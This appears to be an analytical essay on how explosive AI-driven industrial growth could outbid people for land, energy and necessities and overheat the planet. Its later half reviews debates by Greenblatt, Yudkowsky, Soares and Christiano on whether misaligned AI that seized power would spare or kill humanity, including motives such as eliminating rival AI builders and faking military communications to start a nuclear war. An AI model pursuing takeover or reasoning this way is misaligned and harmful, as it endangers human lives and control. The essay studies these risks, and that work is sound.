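Present growth is much slower. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* finds that annual production doubles about every three years. Humanoid robots also need high-precision reducers, gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and exactly. The supply of these gears limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output. To follow Binder's path to tens of millions of robots within a few years, manufacturers would have to greatly expand the supply of such parts or design robots that don't need them.

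Trammell and Korinek say in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that explosive growth could continue only until production ran into limits such as land or energy, both of which people also need.

### Bidding for land and electricity

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek models this competition by treating people and machines alike. Each kind of "entity" uses up part of the economy's output to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies work. Output is

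Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

where Lʰ and Lᵐ are the work that people and machines do, Aʰ and Aᵐ measure how productive each is, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. People and machines share the output between them, so Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y, where each X is the amount one group uses up.

Each unproductive machine uses up more than it adds, so the economy can support fewer people. If machines become productive enough to add more than they use, more machines can support more people. But T does not grow, so if machines keep multiplying, they eventually compete with people for it. Korinek identifies this scarcity as the mechanism that endangers humanity.

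Farmland shows how the competition could work. Suppose one hectare in a sunny place feeds five people, giving them 500 watts of food energy. Sunlight there averages 200 watts per square metre. If solar panels cover half the field and turn 20% of the light into electricity, they supply 200,000 watts, or 400 times as much energy as the food. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, this electricity is worth about $88,000 a year. If the panels and other equipment cost $60,000 a year, a solar company could pay up to $28,000 in rent. To match that rent and keep the field for food, each of the five people would have to pay about $5,600 a year for the land alone.

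Farmers don't face bids like this on most land, because solar companies have plenty of other places to put panels. At the same yield, panels covering about a million square kilometres, less than 1% of the world's land, could supply all 20 terawatts that people use today. After five doublings of energy use, panels would need about a fifth of the world's land. After seven, they would need 86% and would almost certainly compete with farms for space.

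If the five people owned the field, they could lease it to the solar company and buy food with the rent. Not every field could be leased this way, because somebody still has to grow the food. As farmland became scarcer, the price of food would rise until growing it paid as well as generating electricity. People with enough income could still buy food, but those without it would starve even though electricity was abundant.

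This could happen even if AI systems had no aims of their own. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes two scenarios that Korinek developed with Joseph Stiglitz, in which competitors take a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below subsistence. The competitors are autonomous machines in one scenario and rich people who have used technology to make themselves far more intelligent in the other.

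Data centres already compete with people for electricity, but so far only on a small scale. World electricity use has recently grown by about 2.9% a year. Data centres account for only about 8% of this growth, despite expanding by 15% a year, because they are a small part of the total. They probably have little effect on electricity prices worldwide, but they could have a large effect where many share a grid.

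Suppose a town's power station can supply 100 megawatts, the residents use 80, and a new data centre needs 40. Demand now exceeds supply by 20 megawatts, so the price rises until someone uses less. If residents pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and the data centre's owners can afford 50, most of the cuts will fall on residents, starting with the poorest. A new power station would end the shortage, but it takes years to build, and by then the owners may want to expand the data centre.

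Nachtrieb and Smith point out that expensive electricity would also make AI services less profitable and slow the building of data centres. But high prices would mainly stop the least valuable uses, and owners could pay more for electricity as their AI earned more from each unit of it.

Binder expects a similar squeeze at the start of a robot boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. He thinks human employment in factories might rise too, so workers might be able to afford the higher prices. Pensioners on fixed incomes would not have that protection.

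He is less worried about materials. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in his tables, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. The exception is oil, whose cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An oil shortage could hurt people before it slowed robot production, because many farms run on diesel, while a robot factory can run on solar power.

### When nobody makes what people need

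People could also lose necessities that machines have no use for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that prices might rise before some necessities became unavailable. Goods that mostly need computing could still be cheap, so someone might have excellent virtual entertainment but be unable to get antibiotics.

Fixed costs could make this happen quickly. Suppose an insulin factory costs $100 million a year to run, however much it makes, and supplies a million patients for $100 each. If 900,000 of them lose their incomes, the other 100,000 have to pay $1,000 each. If half of them can't afford that, the price for the rest rises to $2,000. The factory may close while thousands of patients still have some money.

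For keeping people supplied, the total they spend matters more than their share of the economy, although Kulveit and colleagues connect the loss of supply to people's shrinking share of resources. A million patients who go on paying $100 each can keep a medicine factory open even if the rest of the economy grows a thousandfold. They would be in danger if their incomes fell, if machines bid up the price of something the factory needed, or if the factory's suppliers stopped serving it. For example, a company that makes glass vials might switch to making parts for data centres.

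Automation might also reduce fixed costs. A workshop of general-purpose robots could make insulin on Monday and vaccines on Tuesday, so it would need fewer customers for each product. But someone would have to assign the robots to make them. Binder calculates that an economy growing at its maximum rate would produce machinery, materials, energy and factories rather than goods for people.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces how the spread of capable AI could leave people unable to afford what they need to survive. Chin thinks society would have trouble stopping this progression at the start, because people want capable AI, and would have to intervene later by managing how AI spreads and making sure people's needs are met.

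He compares the process to the "flash crash" of 2010. Traders had spent years automating the American stock market, which then plunged and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The crash is a reasonable example of a slow change that ends in a sudden failure. The comparison fits food supplies less well, because warehouses hold stocks that give people some time to react. But deaths from starvation, unlike a fall in share prices, can't be reversed.

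Either of these failures could kill billions of people without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even an unprecedented disaster does not automatically lead to extinction, because people live in many places and conditions and some may adapt. A village with its own fields and wells might barely notice the closure of a distant insulin factory, though it could not escape a change in the planet's climate.

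### Heat from industry

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. The electricity a data centre uses for calculations warms the air, and a moving lorry heats its brakes, its tyres and the air around it. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer.

Balbi and Lingam write the balance as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

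S is the sunlight that reaches the planet, and A is the fraction it reflects, about 0.3 for the Earth. Q is the heat that technology adds to each square metre, and T is the surface temperature. σ is a physical constant, and τ allows for the atmosphere's greenhouse effect. If q is the added heat as a fraction of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × ((1 + q)^¼ − 1)

where T₀ is the original temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15°C.

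The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much energy as people use. Human energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, while greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 2.7 watts, nearly 70 times as much. If energy use kept doubling, the heat it adds would quickly reach that level.

| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 2.1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
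|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,210 | 5.9 | 0.7°C | 190 | 27 |
| 10% | 12,100 | 9.2 | 6.9°C | 300 | 43 |
| 18% | 21,500 | 10.1 | 12°C | 330 | 47 |

The first growth rate is the average for world energy use between 1964 and 2024, and the second is the recent rate for data centres. The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight adds about 2.4 watts per square metre. If the climate responded to this heat as strongly as it does to carbon dioxide, the planet would warm by nearly 2°C. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on forecasts for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36°C of warming from waste heat, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44–0.54°C.

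Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that 15% annual growth in the world's energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and their paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step".) Their calculation ignores the greenhouse effect, so it starts from an Earth at about −18°C. Starting from the real temperature would shorten the time to about 62 years. More importantly, they apply the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use. If only the data centres' 0.05 terawatts grew at 15%, the surface would take about 40 years longer to reach the boiling point.

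Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 1975, Sebastian von Hoerner suggested limiting warming from this source to about 1°C, which he thought would correspond to energy use of 2,100 terawatts. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018), he expected the world to reach that limit in about 2050, because Western economies' energy use was then growing by 7% a year. Growth slowed, and the world now uses about 1% of that amount.

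A robot economy could bring such dates close again. If total energy use followed Binder's path for electricity, the first two doublings would take six years. If each later doubling took one or two years, added heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight after 10 to 14 years and 10% after 13 to 20. Binder doesn't make this projection, and more efficient machines would delay the heating. But efficiency would have to double as often as output did just to keep the heat constant.

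People might see the danger and agree on a limit. Chin's example of a successful agreement is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists raised the alarm in 1974, governments signed the treaty in 1987, and it came into force in 1989. That was fast for diplomacy, but an economy that doubled every two years would go through more than seven doublings in those 15 years. Each country would also gain all the output from its extra factories, while the whole world shared the heat.

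Industry could harm the climate sooner through carbon dioxide emissions. If data centres and robot factories ran on coal and gas, these emissions would trap far more heat than the facilities released directly. Binder expects the climate to limit fossil fuel use long before the coal runs out. Switching to solar and nuclear power would remove the emissions but not the waste heat, and the economy would grow more slowly, doubling in about two years instead of one.

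### Where the power comes from

How much heat a power source adds depends on whether its energy would have warmed the Earth anyway. A fusion reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. If it turns 40% of its heat into electricity, it adds 2.5 watts of heat to the planet for every watt of electricity, 1.5 at the reactor and one where someone uses the power. Power beamed down from satellites also adds only new heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

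A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground. The electricity it makes eventually becomes heat, so the total heat barely changes. The panel adds heat only if it reflects less light than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they supplied.

Real panels can do worse than that, because they need more sunlight for each watt of electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. On ground that reflects 20%, the panel absorbs 90% of the sunlight where the ground would have absorbed 80%, which adds half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. On bright desert sand that reflects 35%, it adds 1.25 watts. That is still half as much as the fusion reactor adds, but panels often add the most heat in the empty places where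 they compete least with farms.

Solar power on the ground would heat the Earth less than fusion but take more of the land people need. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, which includes both, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and people would have lost their farmland well before then.

### Room for people and machines

The same growth could make survival much cheaper. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output, which a fully automated economy could provide within a decade or so. If energy use also rose tenfold, to 200 terawatts, the waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C. By these figures, an economy could make everyone rich after three or four doublings, and its added heat would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight only after nine. But at one or two years per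 doubling, the time between those two points is only about 6 to 12 years.

Cheap energy could replace farmland. If lamps and indoor crops turned 1% of the electricity they use into food energy, each person would need 10,000 watts, and feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts. That is four times all the energy people use now, but only 4% of the supply in a 2,000-terawatt economy. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one person's food would cost $2.40 a day.

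At 10 cents it would cost $24, however cheap the lamps and robots had become. Machines lower the price of things they can make more of. But if they keep bidding for energy as fast as they supply it, food could stay expensive even when almost everything else is nearly free.

Korinek suggests paying everyone a regular subsistence income, reserving some property rights for people, and steering technology. The income would work only if it rose with the price of food, because a fixed amount in dollars could become worthless in a few years of fast growth. Reserving farmland and fresh water for people would protect them from being outbid, as long as somebody enforced the rule. It would not protect them from heat, so they would also need a limit on how much energy everyone else could release. New technology could help reduce that heat, for example by making food with less energy or computing with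 less heat.

Industry could also move off the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that several companies plan to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and waste heat can radiate into space. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. A data centre that collects sunlight in orbit and sends down only its results adds almost no heat to the planet. If power were sent down instead, all of it would end up as heat on Earth.

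Less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so machines in space could leave all of the Earth's sunlight to people and give up almost none of the Sun's energy, if whoever directed them chose to. Moving industry into space would be harder, because the first rockets, solar panels and factories would have to come from Earth. Industry would compete with people for land, metal and electricity during the years when it was growing fastest and was still on Earth.

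## Whether anyone would pay to keep people alive

If people have no work to offer that anyone wants, no property that a court would protect, and no way to remove whoever runs the economy, someone else decides whether they live. Mowshowitz says anything people in this position receive is charity, whether it comes from a government or a private donor. He also thinks the cost of keeping them alive would be small compared with total wealth.

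Paying eight billion people $20,000 each per year would cost $160 trillion a year. The world economy currently produces only about $115 trillion a year, but a much larger one could easily afford the payments.

| Size of the economy | Share of output needed | Years to reach that size if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 139% | – |
| 10 times today's | 14% | 7 |
| 100 times | 1.4% | 13 |
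| 1,000 times | 0.14% | 20 |

The expense of keeping people alive is greatest in the early years, when many may already have lost their wages. Money also wouldn't be enough if industry overheated the planet, so whoever kept people alive would have to restrain industry as well as pay for food.

### A few human rulers

Mowshowitz expects that most small groups of human rulers would share some of their wealth but keep control. Greenblatt argued, in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that such rulers could keep everyone else alive without becoming much less competitive.

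The share of its output that a country gives up by supporting its people depends on when it starts paying. Suppose two average countries have reached ten times today's output, and each reinvests half of it and grows by 50% a year. One begins paying every resident $20,000 a year out of money it would have invested. It falls behind at first, but the payments soon become trivial relative to its output, and its economy settles at about 72% of the size of its rival's. If the payments had started at 100 times today's output, the figure would have been 97%. A ruler who feared war might refuse to pay at ten times today's output but hardly notice the cost at 100 times.

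Also, one willing payer could be enough. If ten rulers equally shared an economy that had grown a thousandfold, any one of them could pay the whole cost of keeping people alive with 1.4% of their income. The other nine would still have to allow it, and they might object if they thought the payer was buying political support.

A low cost makes it easier for rulers to keep people alive, but the example of Equatorial Guinea suggests they may still choose not to. If basic health care there had cost $100 per person a year, it would have taken little more than 1% of the government's income from oil and other resources, yet the rulers let children go on dying.

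### AI systems that care slightly

Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to AI rulers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes misaligned AI systems have seized practically all power. He agrees that if these systems cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But he thinks sparing people would take so few of the systems' resources that even a very slight motive could be enough for them to do it.

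Greenblatt's estimate of what an AI would lose by keeping people alive depends on how much it could eventually own. An AI that spreads into space could use the resources of a vast number of galaxies. Sparing people would reduce that total mainly by delaying the spread, because the universe is expanding and a later start puts some distant galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably cause a delay of less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems would ever have.

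Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that a sacrifice being small is not a reason for anyone to make it. He imagines AI systems building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If they left a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault had $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, and he will not send a stranger that much just because he can afford it.

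People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted one and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. AI systems would similarly compare what people offered with what the systems could make using the same sunlight.

Yudkowsky also explains why he doesn't expect AI systems to be content with less. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Some AI systems might well be unambitious, but developers would keep building new ones until they had an ambitious one.

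Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against the claim that people would be safe simply because the solar system is large, but it does not show that AI systems would care nothing for people. If they did care, he points out, the size of the Sun would hardly matter, since a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth would supply the energy every human body needs. He and Greenblatt agree about what a completely indifferent AI would do, but disagree about how likely such an AI is.

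### What it means to care slightly

In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that someone can care slightly about a thing and still spend nothing on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. A billionth of an AI's future resources might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive would choose the galaxy over keeping them alive.

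Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much that was. People often behave this way. Even those who judge actions mainly by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics doubted that this habit would carry over to AI systems trained by trial and error.

An example from a reader of Redwood Research's version shows that whether an AI spares people can depend heavily on how much it would have to give up. Suppose an AI counts each killing as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid doing so. The reader was describing an AI that would slow its expansion to spare people. But if the delay meant losing a whole galaxy of a hundred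 billion stars, worth 100 trillion points, the same AI would kill everyone.

No experiment has shown which kind of caring advanced AI systems would have. Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35% that they would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. The reader who proposed the points estimated a chance of about 1% that training would give them suitable preferences, because he thinks developers who could instil such preferences would probably have prevented a takeover.

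### The cost of waiting

An AI's first mines, factories and power stations would also be on Earth. An AI that wanted to spare the planet could build mostly on the Moon and then on Mercury. Greenblatt thinks this would delay its expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one. The delay would be shorter if the AI expanded at full speed on Earth until it could build shelters, and then paused while it moved people into them.

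In a reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He considered climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible cause of human death than a shell around the Sun.

A month's delay hardly matters to an AI that has no rivals and billions of years ahead of it, but it matters far more in a race. If industry doubles every year, a competitor that doesn't pause will be about 6% larger after a month. If industry doubles every month, the competitor will be twice as large. Christiano therefore thinks the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems, because a delay of a few days could make one side lose even though it would hardly affect AI systems as a whole.

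Greenblatt accepts that slight caring could fail for this reason, and he gives two others. First, an AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1% of what it wanted, which is millions of times more than a billionth. He adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over in the first place and would be readier to make deals with people. Second, an AI might never get round to saving people. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, and keeping people alive might be such a task for an AI.

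### Other reasons to kill

Soares describes an AI that has no regard for people. It would use the energy stored in plants and animals as well as the energy of the Sun, since it could have both. It would also have a reason to kill people, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all forever.

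Christiano disagrees in the case of a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that several AI guards for each person would be practical, since they need not use much more energy than the person does.

A weaker AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill most of them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. One reader of Greenblatt's notes worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking military communications, if it had enough robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people.

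Greenblatt also pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Killing many people provokes resistance, and an AI already gaining power step by step would get little from it. Critics replied that coup leaders usually want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. This makes the comparison weak, but Greenblatt's point about resistance holds whether or not the AI needs people.

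People who lost power gradually might avoid this danger, because an AI would have no reason to fight people who had already handed over the army and the factories. They could still die from industrial growth, and they might give AI systems a reason to fight if they tried to take control back.

An AI might also have its own plans for people or for the Earth. People feature heavily in its training data, so it could develop strong but strange preferences about them. It might want to rewire everyone's brain so that they approved of it, or to remove people to restore the Earth's ecosystems. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely, partly because he expects that an AI that thought about its aims would settle on less specific ones.

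### Other reasons to preserve people

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive to study them, or in case it later met aliens who would pay for their survival. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would store records of human brains and sell them to aliens.

An AI might also spare people out of caution about powers it doesn't know about. Christiano suggests that people elsewhere could run simulations in which AI systems wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that wasn't sure whether it was in such a simulation might behave kindly just in case. Some of these writers also discuss "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate still cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. An AI might spare people here because it expects beings elsewhere to do something it values in return.

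Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for AI systems to keep people alive, provided that the systems take acausal trade seriously and nobody pays more for a different outcome. The second condition is a big assumption. A reader noted that some buyers might want a frozen copy of humanity from before the takeover, and others might want a zoo. An AI unsure of its future customers might prefer stored copies of people because it could sell them to more buyers.

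Nobody can test these arguments today, so they are a poor basis for reassurance. Christiano's comparison with human spending is easier to assess. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods that most others don't believe in. If AI systems had aims as varied as ours, some might well spend a trivial sum on us. But people formed those habits while living among others whose goodwill they needed, and AI systems might not develop under those conditions.

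### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt, unusually, shows how he reached his numbers. He started with an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

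He then added the other dangers. AI systems that actively wanted to harm people contributed perhaps an 8% chance of mass death, half of it extinction. If industrial growth did not cause extinction, he expected the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Altogether he put the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

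0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

| Who | Estimate, if misaligned AI takes over | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction | Adds up guesses for each cause of death |
| Christiano | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths | Sparing people is cheap, but AI systems may be at war |
| Greenblatt, in an earlier comment under Soares's post | At first a 50% chance that over 99% of people die; later 20% | AI systems may trade or be slightly kind |

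Soares gave no figure, and said he was not arguing with high confidence that people would get no future at all. After publishing his notes, Greenblatt raised to 35% his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity.

These figures are the personal judgements of only two people, Greenblatt and Christiano, who both took part in the discussion under Soares's post, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and says the difference between an expected death toll of 25% and one of 90% shouldn't much change what anyone does.

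The estimates also assume that misaligned AI seizes power. They don't apply to human rulers, and they only partly fit gradual disempowerment. If nobody fought, the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to the takeover itself would mostly disappear. But competition drives the gradual process, and it is also one of the main reasons he gives why AI that cared slightly about people might not keep them alive. His 25% estimate for industrial growth could therefore be too low for a world in which many AI-run companies and states were competing.

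### Living as dependants

The definition of survival in these estimates can be very weak. In his earlier comment, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if AI systems let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then allowed human civilisation to end. He was stricter in his notes, where he counted it as extinction if everyone was dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He also counted it as death if an AI altered someone's mind so much, without informed consent, that they became a very different person.

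The ways of preserving people that use the fewest resources would also change their lives the most. An AI could boil the oceans and keep people in sealed shelters, or it could scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks scanning people and running them this way might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He doesn't count scanning as death if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. Another reader thought that many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, would rather die than have an AI copy them and trade them to aliens. An AI could also store the copies without ever running them, and Greenblatt agrees that this would be the same as death.

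An AI might need only slightly more resources to keep people comfortable than to keep them barely alive. Most of the sacrifice comes at the start, when it has to slow down or build shelters. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose far less by giving people an entire star a few decades later than by the initial delay. So if an AI wanted people to live well, it could easily provide for them. But an AI that kept them only to study or sell would have no reason to offer more than that purpose required.

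People disagree about whether losing control to AI would be doom if humans still lived comfortably. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on a forum for people interested in effective charity, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. But one participant in the discussion considered even a bloodless takeover that rapidly improved human welfare to be doom if the AI also prevented people from settling space, because so much future value would be lost.

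Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, even if people remain alive and prosperous. If AI systems decided that eight billion people were too many, or that nobody should have children, people could not oppose the decision by voting or going on strike.

People would also depend on their keeper continuing to support them. If the chance of support ending were 1% each year, they would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. At 0.1% a year, they would have about the same chance of keeping it for a thousand years. The falling cost of support would help, since an AI that had already paid for the expensive early years would save almost nothing by stopping, but it would not protect people from a new ruler or a new AI with different aims.
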